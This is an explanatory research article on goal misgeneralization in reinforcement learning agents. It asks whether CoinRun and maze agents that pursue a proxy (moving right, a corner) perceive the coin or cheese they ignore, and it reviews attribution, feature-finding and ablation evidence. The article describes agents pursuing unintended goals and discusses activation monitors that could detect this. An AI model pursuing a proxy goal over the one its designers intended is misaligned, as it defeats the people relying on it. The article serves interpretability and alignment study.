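# Whether misgeneralizing reinforcement learning agents perceive the target they ignore

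## Which agents ignore their target, and what would count as seeing it?

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an AI agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. The standard examples come from two small video games played by reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. In CoinRun, an agent learns to fetch a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually runs past it to the end of the level. In the maze game, a mouse learns to fetch a piece of cheese from the top-right corner, and it often still goes to that corner after the cheese has moved. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated both failures in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

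The target is the object that earned the reward, the coin or the cheese. The proxy is whatever the agent pursues instead, such as moving right or reaching the top-right corner. The two coincide in training because an agent that always moves right collects the coin as reliably as one that looks for coins, and earns the same reward. Moving the target separates them, but it doesn't show whether anything inside the network registers the coin as the agent runs past.

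### The two games

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never played. The character starts on the far left and the coin lies on the far right, with stationary and moving obstacles between them. Touching an obstacle kills the character immediately. The coin is the only source of reward, and a level ends when the character dies, collects the coin or reaches 1,000 time steps. A program generates each level from a random seed, so an agent that trains on enough levels cannot succeed by memorising moves.

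Later that year, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, included a revised CoinRun in Procgen, a suite of sixteen games with machine-generated levels. In Maze, another game in the suite, a mouse has to find the only piece of cheese in a maze ranging from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares.

Langosco and colleagues changed the test levels in CoinRun and the training levels in the maze game. They trained the CoinRun agent on the ordinary levels, where the coin is against the wall at the right end, and tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere the character can reach. The original maze game puts the cheese on a random square. They trained the mouse with the cheese fixed in the top-right corner, then tested it with the cheese placed at random again. They also trained fifteen networks, numbered n = 1 to 15, with the cheese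 on a random free square in the top-right n × n area. Most of the evidence about the inside of a maze agent concerns the n = 5 network, which Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) analyzed in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*.

"Ignore" describes the CoinRun agent better than it describes the mouse. Some coins lie in the character's path, so the useful comparison is with an agent that cannot detect the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues trained their own CoinRun agent and recorded nearly the same rewards when they made the coin invisible. In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain a gap that small. Langosco and colleagues also calculated how often an agent would run into an invisible coin, and their agent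 reached the real one more often than that. The coin may therefore slightly influence the agent's behaviour, but scores alone can neither establish this nor rule it out.

The mouse, by contrast, walks past its target in only a minority of mazes. Mini and colleagues tested the n = 5 network in 5,239 mazes where the cheese lay outside its training region and the path to the cheese branched off from the path to the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. On that figure alone, it looks unlikely that the mouse is totally blind to the cheese.

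### What the agent receives and computes

At each time step the agent receives only one 64-by-64-pixel colour image. Langosco and colleagues left out the recurrent components that would carry information between steps, and they did not feed in several frames at once, so the agent chooses each action from the current image alone.

The picture passes through a series of convolutional layers, each of which slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. Each of these numbers is an activation, and the grid of numbers from one filter is a channel. A channel keeps the layout of the picture, so a high activation in its upper left is a response to something in the upper left of the game. The maze network has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Mini and colleagues did most of their work at a point about halfway through the network,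 where there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 activations, or 32,768 in total.

These layers form a trunk shared by two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor assigns a probability to each available action, and the agent samples its next move from those probabilities. The critic estimates how much reward is still to come, but it doesn't affect the agent's moves during play. In CoinRun only the coin gives reward, so Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, interpret this estimate as the probability of completing the level, discounted for delay. A coin could raise the estimate without changing the actor's probabilities, so a finding about one output can't be assumed to hold for the other.

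Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO) for 200 million time steps on 100,000 generated levels. After the agent plays, PPO compares how well each action turned out with the critic's estimate, then makes the actions that beat the estimate more probable and the others less probable. It limits how far one update can shift those probabilities, and it also trains the critic to estimate reward more accurately.

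Not every CoinRun agent in this literature fits that description. Shah and colleagues used a different training algorithm and gave their agent an LSTM, which has memory, so arguments that assume an agent has no memory do not apply to it. Hilton and colleagues trained a memoryless agent with PPO, but they used a smaller network of five convolutional layers and the original CoinRun, which, unlike the Procgen version, shows the character's speed in a corner of the image. A result about one of these agents is good evidence about the others, but not proof.

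The two games also differ in how much of the level the image shows. In the maze, it shows the whole level, except in a special mode for testing memory, where Procgen restricts the view to a patch around the mouse. Outside that mode, the cheese is always in the image, but it is tiny, because fitting a full board of 25 × 25 squares into an image 64 pixels across leaves each square about two and a half pixels wide.

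In CoinRun, the image is a window that stays centred on the character. The coin is visible only when the character is near it, and a memoryless agent retains nothing of the coin once it leaves the image. During training the coin always lay ahead, and Hilton and colleagues note that coins never appeared in the left half of their agent's images. A coin that the character has just jumped over therefore appears in a part of the image where none appeared during training.

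### Failing to see and failing to want

These agents keep many of their skills when they ignore their target. The project page *Goal Misgeneralization*, which accompanies the paper by Shah and colleagues, has videos of a CoinRun agent that dodges monsters and obstacles all the way to the end of the level, where it stays without the coin until time runs out. In an ordinary breakdown, the skills themselves fail, and Langosco and colleagues' conference slides give the example of a CoinRun agent whose images have the wrong contrast. An agent that steers round a saw must register the saw in some way, but it could run right and stay alive without ever registering the coin.

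The agent may ignore the target because of a perceptual failure, meaning that nothing inside it registers the target in its current location. It may instead have a motivational failure, where it registers the target but isn't moved to act. Both failures can produce exactly the same behavior.

The usual definitions of goal misgeneralization concern only behaviour, so they do not settle whether an agent perceives the target it ignores. Langosco and colleagues take the path $\tau$ that an agent follows through the game and compare two probabilities. The first, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, is the probability that something pursuing a reward would produce that path, averaged over many candidate rewards. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, is the probability that a mechanism with no goal would produce it, averaged over many such mechanisms. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward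 in the test and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. An agent with no coin detector can satisfy this inequality as easily as one with an excellent detector. Shah and colleagues ask whether the agent performs some unintended task well while remaining capable of the intended one, and they state that their definition requires no internal representation of a goal.

Researchers have nonetheless leaned towards the view that the CoinRun agent doesn't perceive the coin. Langosco and colleagues write that such an agent "might not recognize the coin" when it isn't in its usual place. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations and compared several rules for when it should ask. Asking helped under every rule, but the rules based on the agent's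 internal state made it ask only after it had made a mistake. Their further investigation suggested that the internal state "does not represent the coin at all".

If that is right, it limits what anyone can do about the failure. A monitor that reads the network's activations cannot warn that the agent is passing a coin, because the activations carry no sign of one, and no adjustment can strengthen a signal that does not exist. The remedy has to come from training that builds the missing detector, for instance with coins in varied places. A motivational failure leaves more to work with: a monitor could pick up the coin signal, and an edit to the network might give it more weight. The diagnosis also affects how much these games show about wrong goals in general. An agent that detects the coin and leaves it is a much closer model of a system that understands what its designers wanted and does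 something else. (Whether an agent can be said to prefer a proxy to something it does not detect is a further, partly philosophical question.)

### Four claims about seeing

"The agent sees the coin" can mean at least four things, each stronger than the one before, and evidence for one does not establish the stronger ones. As an example of how they differ, suppose a garden sprinkler runs every evening, and one evening it runs in the rain.

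1. The target is in the pixels: the image that the agent receives contains it. In the garden, rain is falling. That can be so while nothing whatever changes in the sprinkler's control box.
2. The target is decodable: someone could recover its presence or position from the activations, whether or not the network uses it. Say the control box logs temperature and daylight. A patient reader could work out from the logs which evenings were wet, although the box has no rain gauge.
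3. The network has a detector: some channel, or some fixed weighted mix of channels (a "direction" in activation space), responds to the target more than to other things. Now the box does have a rain gauge, and the gauge responds whenever it rains, but its wire ends in the air.
4. The detector is used: changing it changes the agent's actions or its value estimate. Here the wire runs to the valve, and rain shuts off the water.

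In a perceptual failure, the moved target is present in the input pixels but is not represented in the network. In a motivational failure, a detector responds to the target in its new place, but the agent still does not go for it. In an intermediate case, the target can be decoded from the logs although the network has no detector for it. Whether this counts as seeing the target is open to dispute, because the person reading the logs may be doing the recognition that the network never does.

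The stronger claims require a detector that works where the target now is. A channel that responds to coins beside a wall may not respond to a coin on an open platform. A claim that the agent uses the detector should also specify which output it affects and how strongly. The detector might feed the critic but not the actor, or it might push the actor towards the coin too weakly to overcome a push to the right. In both cases the agent registers the coin but keeps running, so the failure is motivational.

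Researchers have three main tools for telling these possibilities apart. Attribution divides a network's output among the input pixels or activations according to how much each contributed. Probing trains a small model, the probe, to predict from the activations a fact such as whether a coin is visible. Intervention changes the image or the activations, or cuts a connection inside the network, and records the effect on the output.

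Only intervention directly tests whether an agent uses a detector. Hilton and colleagues did this with a CoinRun agent by blocking the signal from its saw detector to later layers of the network. The share of levels the agent lost to saws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other skills showed no measurable change, so the agent was using the detector. When they instead left the network unedited and made the saws invisible, the agent lost 32.20% of levels to saws. The network evidently had other ways of detecting saws, and a search for a coin detector has to allow for the same possibility.

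## Does a CoinRun agent have a coin detector?

At least one CoinRun agent has a coin detector, provided the coin is in its usual place. Hilton and colleagues trained this agent on the original game for about two billion time steps, until it failed only around one level in 200. In the third of its five convolutional layers, they found a feature that responds strongly to coins and usually raises the critic's estimate of the agent's chance of completing the level. (Each feature is a fixed mix of channels, though most in this network are almost entirely one channel.) There is much less evidence that the agent acts on this feature than that it acts on its saw detector.

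### What the third layer responds to

To find out what a channel detects, researchers often start from random noise and adjust the image step by step until the channel responds as strongly as possible. This works well for networks trained on photographs. For the CoinRun network it produced only featureless clouds of colour, and none of the variations that Hilton and colleagues tried made a noticeable difference. They think this is because CoinRun takes little visual skill. The game has only a handful of visual patterns, so an agent can tell a coin from a saw by a small configuration of pixels. A filter tuned to that configuration may behave unpredictably on images unlike those in the game.

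Hilton and colleagues instead took a few thousand of the images that the agent received while playing and, for each feature, picked out the patches where that feature responded most strongly. The patches for one feature showed coins, while those for others showed saws, enemies, the ends of platforms or the edges of boxes. The researchers labeled the features by hand, and they warn that a limited number of patches may not give a complete picture of a feature.

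Repeating the search separately for each position in the image showed that the coin feature also responded strongly to a white square in the top-left corner. That corner holds the speed display, where a white square on the left means that the character is moving right at full speed. The feature can therefore be called a coin detector only outside that corner. The left half of the map, where coins never appeared, was mostly blank, so it doesn't show how the feature would respond to a coin that the character has already passed.

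Features as clear as these appeared mainly in the third layer, which Hilton and colleagues attribute to the small size of their network. The design they started from had 12 convolutional layers instead of five, and its object detectors were spread over several layers and mixed with features that are harder to interpret. Langosco and colleagues' agents have deeper networks of that kind, so failing to find a clear coin channel in one of them would be only weak evidence that the agent has no coin detector.

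### Dividing the critic's estimate among the activations

A feature can respond to coins without affecting the output. To find out which responses contributed to the critic's estimate, Hilton and colleagues used an attribution method called integrated gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to divide a network's output among its inputs. Hilton and colleagues instead divided the critic's estimate among the activations of the third layer.

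Let $x$ be the image, $a = A(x)$ the activations in the third layer, and $F$ all the computation after that layer, so that the critic's estimate is $V(x)=F(a)$. A simple measure of what a single activation $a_i$ contributes is its size multiplied by the slope of $F$ with respect to it, $a_i\,\partial F/\partial a_i$. This measure fails where the output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the measure gives the input a contribution of zero, even though the input alone produced the output.

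Integrated gradients avoids the problem by adding up the slope all the way from zero. Multiply every activation by a number $\alpha$ and let $\alpha$ grow from 0 to 1, so that the layer moves in a straight line from complete silence to its actual state. By the chain rule, the output changes along the way at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F(\alpha a)=\sum_i a_i\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a).$$

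Integrating both sides from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$ gives

$$V(x)-F(0)=\sum_i \left[a_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the attribution to activation $i$. The attributions add up to the difference between the critic's estimate for this image, $V(x)$, and its estimate when every activation in the layer is zero, $F(0)$. Hilton and colleagues found that $F(0)$ was of the same order as the critic's average estimate, so they describe positive attribution as good news about the agent's chances and negative attribution as bad news.

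Take a made-up critic with only two activations, $c$ for the coin and $w$ for the wall, and suppose that

$$F(c,w)=0.80+0.03c+0.02cw.$$

For an image with $c=2$ and $w=1$, the estimate is 0.90, which is 0.10 above the estimate for a silent layer. The slope is $0.03+0.02w$ in the coin direction and $0.02c$ in the wall direction. Partway along the line, $c=2\alpha$ and $w=\alpha$, so the two attributions are

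$$\text{coin: }\;2\int_0^1(0.03+0.02\alpha)\,d\alpha=0.08,\qquad \text{wall: }\;1\int_0^1 0.04\alpha\,d\alpha=0.02.$$

They add up to 0.10, as they should. The simple measure would have given 0.10 and 0.04, which is too much in total. (Hilton and colleagues approximated the integral using ten values of $\alpha$, from 0.1 to 1. Averaging over those ten values here gives 0.082 and 0.022, so in practice the sum is slightly off.)

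Without the wall ($c=2$, $w=0$), the estimate is 0.86, so the coin alone adds 0.06, although its attribution was 0.08. The wall alone adds nothing, although its attribution was 0.02. An attribution divides up the total for one image and doesn't predict what the coin would contribute in a different one.

The gap between an activation's credit and the effect of removing it can be much wider. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, here 1 and 3. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the input of 1, while an older method from economics assigns half to each. They call preferring one answer over the other somewhat subjective. If the inputs were a coin activation of 1 and a wall activation of 3, integrated gradients would give the coin all the credit, even though removing the wall would reduce the output to zero.

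Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues later proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It covers methods, including integrated gradients, whose attributions add up to the change in output and which treat non-interacting features separately. For reasonably flexible networks, and without further assumptions, such attributions can't be relied on to beat random guessing about how the output would respond to a change in a feature. The output doesn't always rise with a feature that has a positive attribution, and it may still depend on a feature whose attribution is zero. The coin attributions may still be correct, but they can't replace changing the coin signal and watching the output.

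### A short list of features

The third layer has 32 channels and well over ten thousand activations, each with its own attribution in every image. To get a manageable number of features, Hilton and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), building on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018). They put the attributions from a few thousand images into a table with a row for every position in every image and a column for every channel. NMF then finds a small set of channel mixes that can be added together, in non-negative amounts, to approximate each row.

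Suppose a table has three channels and three rows: (0, 4, 1), (0, 8, 2) and (3, 0, 0). Two features reproduce it exactly. The feature (0, 4, 1) occurs once in the first row and twice in the second, and the feature (1, 0, 0) occurs three times in the third. If the first two rows come from places with coins, then (0, 4, 1) is a coin feature, and it consists mostly of the second channel.

Since the amounts cannot be negative, features can't cancel each other out. In Olah and colleagues' experience, the resulting groups are more independent and more meaningful than groups without this constraint. But attributions can be negative, so Hilton and colleagues separated the table's positive and negative parts and stacked them as extra rows before factorizing.

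NMF also works on a table of activations. Olah and colleagues recommend activations for showing what a network detected and attributions for showing what caused its output. When Hilton and colleagues extracted 16 features from the activations, one was for coins, but the first few were for walls, the end of a platform and the speed display. When they extracted only four features from the attributions to the critic's estimate, one was for saws, one for coins, one for enemies moving left, and one for the character itself or an enemy moving right.

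The coin's place on a list of four is good evidence that the coin feature contributed to the critic's estimate on ordinary levels. The signs mostly fit too, since attribution was usually positive for coins and negative for enemies. Attribution was also concentrated in very few places. In one image, ten combinations of place and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total, ignoring signs. These results concern only the critic, which Hilton and colleagues focused on, although the same method can also divide up the actor's outputs.

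### A false coin and two blinded agents

Hilton and colleagues also searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the critic had estimated. At one such moment, the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step. A curved yellow-brown shape in the background happened to appear next to a wall, and the network misidentified it as a coin.

This is the closest thing to an experiment on the coin signal. Something that only looked like a coin raised the estimate by three points, out of the five that an estimate of 95% could gain. But the jump was too brief to affect the agent's behaviour, so it is evidence about the critic alone. The wall also complicates the result. Judging by the filter sizes, each activation in the third layer depends on a patch of the image 24 pixels square, which has room for a coin and part of the wall beside it. A single channel could therefore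 respond much more to a coin beside a wall than to a coin alone, and the false coin can't distinguish such a channel from one that responds to coins anywhere.

A second mistake was in the opposite direction. The grey-blue character was crouching against a mottled background and triggered the saw feature, which lowered the estimate from 94% to 85% for one time step. Most features in that image had substantial positive and negative attribution, and Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this. Attribution seems to be least reliable in unusual images like this one, where it would be most useful.

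They made the saw edit described earlier, and another for enemies moving left, in the same way. If $v$ is the direction of a feature in activation space, the matrix

$$P=I-\frac{vv^{\mathsf T}}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

removes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. They built this matrix into the weights of the following layer, so that the later layers no longer received the feature. Because each feature was nearly a single channel, the edit was close to disconnecting that channel. They then ran each agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what it had collided with when it failed.

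| Levels failed (%) | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Each edit mostly damaged the skill it targeted. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also caused some collisions with right-moving enemies, possibly because enemies can change direction. Collisions result from the actor's moves, so these two features influence the actor and not just the critic.

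Removing the saw feature increased saw failures by only 39% as much as making the saws invisible did. Hilton and colleagues repeated the procedure and raised this figure to around 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network therefore had other ways of detecting saws that neither the list of features nor the editing had isolated.

They report no such edit for the coin. Counting failures on ordinary levels would have been a poor way to test one, because an agent without its coin feature would still reach the coin if it kept running right. A better test would remove the feature and measure how far the critic's estimate falls when a coin comes into view, or how the actor's probabilities change near a coin that is off the agent's route. Without such a test, the only evidence that the critic uses the coin feature is attributions and one false coin, and there is no comparable evidence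 for the actor.

### Coin or wall

Some attributions had the wrong sign. In one image the saw feature had positive attribution at one place and negative attribution right beside it, although saws are harmful to the agent. Hilton and colleagues' best guess was collinearity, where two things occur together so regularly that it's impossible to separate their effects using the training data. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level.

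They illustrate the idea with a critic whose estimate ought to go up by 2% when the end of the level comes into view. It could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall. It could equally well add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. As long as the two always appear together, both critics give the same estimates and make the same errors, so training has no reason to favour either. In fact any pair of numbers that adds up to 2% will do, including nothing for the coin and 2% for the wall. The critics disagree only when the coin leaves the wall:

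| What the image shows | Coin +1%, wall +1% | Coin +3%, wall −1% | Coin 0%, wall +2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall (training) | +2% | +2% | +2% |
| Coin with no end wall in view | +1% | +3% | 0% |
| End wall with no coin | +1% | −1% | +2% |

The first critic assigns the same value to the coin and the bare wall. The second critic's value estimate rises more for a coin in the middle of the level than it did for the end of a training level, and it falls at the bare wall. The third critic doesn't react to the coin at all. An agent's success on ordinary levels is equally compatible with all three. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) points out that the coin and the end of the level were likewise indistinguishable as the source of reward during training.

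Attribution can distinguish these critics because each adds two numbers, and integrated gradients returns exactly those numbers. A clearly positive coin attribution would therefore rule out the third critic. In a real network, however, the coin feature may itself depend partly on the wall, as the 24-pixel patches allow. Its attribution on training levels would then include some of the wall's contribution, and that part would disappear when the coin moved.

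The split found in one network also may not carry over to another. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that equally good models can rank collinear features in opposite orders of importance. If two features are interchangeable in the data, retraining with a different random seed reverses their order half the time. The theorem covers overall importance rankings, not the signs of attributions in a single image. A coin and a wall are also not fully interchangeable, since they look different and one may be easier to learn. Still, a coin feature with a strong positive attribution in Hilton and colleagues' network is only modest evidence that another CoinRun agent's critic relies more on the coin than on the wall.

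A feature can also have a negative attribution because the network uses it to correct another feature. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives a small example in which the first input is a signal plus interference and the second is the interference alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the second input gets a weight of −1 although it carries no information about the signal. Similarly, if a coin channel also responded slightly to walls, later layers could correct for this by subtracting the wall channel. The wall would then have a negative attribution even if it did not make the agent's situation worse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) lists integrated gradients among the methods that assign importance to inputs that only help remove interference.

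### The same network with the coin moved

Hilton and colleagues analyzed their agent only on levels with the coin at the end. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, jbkjr (Jack Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) ran the same network on levels with the coin elsewhere. They wanted to check that the published network, with its coin feature, failed in the same way as their own agents.

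The agent ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level, unless it ran into the coin by accident. jbkjr and Langosco mention this check in a footnote and give no success rates, so we can't tell whether the agent collected slightly more coins than chance would explain. Hilton noted in a comment that their altered levels came from the Procgen version of the game, which lacks the speed display. But the agent still reached the end of the level, so the missing display can't have disabled the agent altogether.

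This agent learned to detect coins, so the lack of a coin detector can't explain why it ignores them. That counts against the suggestion that CoinRun agents do not represent the coin at all, at least as a claim about every agent and every level. The failure may still be perceptual rather than motivational, because the coin feature may not respond to a coin that has moved away from the wall.

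## What happens to the coin signal when the coin is moved?

When the coin is moved away from the end of the level, most signs that the critic responds to it disappear. jbkjr and Langosco reported this in June 2021, after running Hilton and colleagues' attribution tools on levels with the coin in random places. They wanted to know whether the critic still assigned value to the coin while the actor ran past it, or whether neither output responded to it. Their results favour the second answer. They are much weaker evidence on whether the coin feature itself still responds, and whether the failure is perceptual or motivational depends on that.

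### Attribution on the altered levels

The coin's usual positive attribution generally vanished on the altered levels. jbkjr and Langosco show this with example images but don't count how many coins lost it, so there could be quite a few exceptions.

jbkjr and Langosco then repeated the feature search on images from the altered levels. Coins now appeared among the strongest patches for several features instead of one, sometimes together with saws and sometimes with coloured ground. No feature seemed to respond to coins regardless of their surroundings. They call these results somewhat inconclusive, because the network appeared sensitive to the coin in a way they couldn't identify.

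A plot of the critic's estimate over one whole episode gave a clearer result. The estimate rose far more as the agent was about to reach the right-hand wall than near the coin. jbkjr and Langosco thought a reaction to the coin was plausible but not certain. Some of the rise at the wall may come from discounting rather than from recognising a wall. The critic discounts reward by 0.1% per time step, so a coin 100 steps away is worth $0.999^{100}\approx 0.90$ of a coin at hand, and on an ordinary level the estimate should rise by about a tenth over the last 100 steps. But if the estimate tracked the coin's actual position, it should not rise as the agent approaches a bare wall.

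### Hilton's objections

In a comment on the post, Hilton agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level and not the coin. He was less convinced by the evidence from inside the network.

The missing speed display was one reason. The coin feature responds to that display as well as to coins, so the altered levels changed two things at once, and either could have affected the attributions. Hilton pointed out that he and his colleagues had published weights for both versions of the game, so anyone could test the two changes separately. (The post doesn't make explicit whether the attribution maps come from Hilton's network or from jbkjr and Langosco's own. Hilton's comment assumes that they come from his.)

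Another objection is that jbkjr and Langosco used the altered levels both to find the features and to compute the attributions, so NMF may leave out a feature whose attributions have shrunk but not fallen to zero. If NMF minimizes squared error, as it commonly does, then cutting the coin's attribution to a fifth cuts the error from leaving it out to a twenty-fifth. Hilton suggested finding the features on ordinary levels and then measuring their attributions on the altered ones. The coin feature might still have some attribution there.

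He also warned against reading too much into the patches. They show only the strongest responses, so a feature that gives coins a small weight can still have coins in most of its patches. In his own work, every patch for one feature showed a saw, although the feature often responded to platforms without saws. The several mixed features on the altered levels may therefore depend less on coins than they appear to.

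### A quieter detector or indifferent later layers

Hilton's last point raises the question of whether the problem is perceptual or motivational. If the coin feature really has less attribution on the altered levels, the layers below it may activate it less, or the layers above it may give it less weight in the critic's estimate. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture of both.

Integrated gradients makes the two parts explicit. At any one place in the image, let $c$ be the activation of the coin feature, $a$ all the activations in its layer, and $F$ the rest of the computation up to the critic's estimate. The attribution to the coin is then

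$$c\times\bar s,\qquad \bar s=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial c}(\alpha a)\,d\alpha,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average slope of the estimate with respect to the coin feature. The product is zero if either factor is zero.

Two made-up networks each have a coin feature with activation $c$, and $w$ is 1 when there is a wall beside the coin and 0 otherwise. In network A, the estimate is $0.80+0.04c$, and $c$ is 2 for a coin beside a wall and 0 anywhere else. In network B, the estimate is $0.80+0.04cw$, and $c$ is 2 for every coin. Both networks give 0.88 for a coin beside a wall and 0.80 for a coin in the open, and in both the attribution to the coin in the open is exactly zero.

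Network A has a perceptual failure, at least in this layer, because nothing there responds to the moved coin. In Network B, the layer responds to it at full strength, but later layers don't use that signal. The value of $c$ distinguishes the two cases, which an attribution map can't do. This would be easy to check in Hilton's network, where the coin feature is almost entirely one channel, by recording that channel's activation at the coin's position with the coin beside the end wall and then away from it. jbkjr and Langosco's post gives attributions and patches but not this comparison.

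Even if the activation were strong, we would still need to examine the actor, because $\bar s$ is the critic's slope and the actor's outputs have their own slopes.

### Why a map needs an experiment

Attribution maps laid over an image are a kind of saliency map, a heat map of the regions that matter most to a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used such maps to explain game-playing agents. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

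Atrey and colleagues found that the brightness of a tunnel on a saliency map for Breakout depends heavily on the tunnel's location, much as the coin's attribution seems to depend on where the coin is. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and agents often clear a tunnel through them. The tunnel is bright on the saliency map, and a popular explanation is that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, a tunnel somewhere else should be just as bright. When Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks sideways, the tunnel became fainter in some positions and brighter in others, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the original pattern.

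Conversely, a coin could keep its attribution while the agent's treatment of it changed. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as bright as the character in the attribution maps. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The score's brightness over time stayed much the same, but the agent's rewards fell by different amounts, and changes in brightness correlated only weakly with changes in reward (0.041 to 0.274).

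Atrey and colleagues recommend changing the state of the game while preserving the concept under test. Moving the coin does this, since a coin in the middle of the level is still a coin and still earns the reward. The 2021 study was therefore the right kind of check, and it counts against the idea that the critic values coins wherever they are. But they also warn of "fat-hand" interventions, which alter something relevant besides their intended target. Removing the speed display while moving the coin is an example.

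Adding and erasing objects can also show what a response to them means. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) examined a learned reward function in a small game where the goal appeared at random in one of two corners. The function was supposed to output 1 when the agent reached the goal. With the goal erased, its output was still close to 1. With goals in both corners, its output was close to 0 even though the agent had just reached one, and with many goals it was negative. The function evidently responded to the absence of goals rather than their presence.

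These cautions still largely apply. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) refers readers to Atrey and colleagues for a detailed analysis of saliency maps, and *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the use of these maps on such agents as primarily exploratory.

### The critic with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues tested the critic of their own CoinRun agent more directly in 2022. They took 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin in view and some without, and compared the critic's average estimates. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere. Having a coin in view had no significant effect on them at any stage.

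Every training coin was at the end of the level, so a critic that valued only coins in their usual place should still have responded to some of the coins there. This critic seems to have relied on the wall and given the coin little or no weight, unlike the critic in Hilton's network. Hilton's network was smaller and had about ten times as much training, so this kind of difference isn't surprising.

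"No significant effect" doesn't mean no effect, though. Suppose that each group in the comparison had 100 images, and that the critic's estimates varied from image to image with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The difference between two group averages would then have a margin of error of

$$1.96\times 10\times\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{100}+\tfrac{1}{100}}\approx 2.8\text{ points}.$$

The false coin in Hilton's network raised the estimate by three points for one time step, and an effect of that size would barely show up. These numbers are only illustrative, and the test would be much more sensitive with pairs of images that differ only in the coin. Effects with opposite signs can also cancel out in an average, for instance if a coin raises the estimate on a safe platform and lowers it next to an enemy.

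Langosco and colleagues also made maps from the gradient of the estimate with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the estimate would change if that pixel changed slightly. The end wall was prominent on both ordinary and altered levels, and coins, enemies and saws were occasionally prominent. The gradients' signs were hard to interpret (saws, for example, sometimes appeared to raise the estimate), so Langosco and colleagues relied only on their size. They concluded that the wall seemed more important than the coin but that the coin might still matter somewhat.

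The maps are also of little use for separating a coin from the wall beside it, because of two processing steps. Langosco and colleagues divided each map by its own largest value, so a coin with the same gradient looks fainter when a wall is also in view. They then blurred the maps, which mixes the coin with anything touching it.

### Why the critic's indifference is weak evidence of blindness

Let $h$ be the list of numbers that the shared trunk passes to the actor and the critic. In the simplest case, the critic's estimate is a weighted sum $V=v\cdot h+b$, and the actor computes a score $u_k\cdot h+b_k$ for each action $k$. If a coin in the image changes $h$ by $\Delta$, the critic's estimate changes by $v\cdot\Delta$. This change is zero when $\Delta$ is perpendicular to $v$, however large $\Delta$ is.

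For example, suppose $h$ contains just two numbers, one for the wall and one for the coin, and $v=(1,0)$. The trunk then encodes the coin perfectly, but the coin has no effect on the critic's output. If the wall already predicts the reward, training puts little pressure on the critic to use the second number. The actor has its own weights, and the coin would change its probabilities unless it shifted every action's score by the same amount.

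In Langosco and colleagues' other experiment, the actor's and critic's outputs did diverge. They let the character walk through the end wall. The critic's value estimates were highest just to the left of the wall. If the actor had been heading for where those estimates were highest, the agent would have stayed there or come back after passing through. Instead, it kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall, so the true rate of stopping is unlikely to be above about 2.6%.

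Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic's proxy is the wall, while the actor's is moving right. The actor never had to choose between the two during training, because the level ended when the agent reached the coin at the wall.

The experiment also bears on whether agents are blind to the objects they ignore. The critic gets all its information from the trunk, so something in the trunk must distinguish images near the wall from others. The actor had access to the same trunk, but the agent kept going. An agent that runs past an object may therefore still have a trunk that registers it. This is only a possibility for the coin, because the critic does not respond to it as strongly as it does to the wall.

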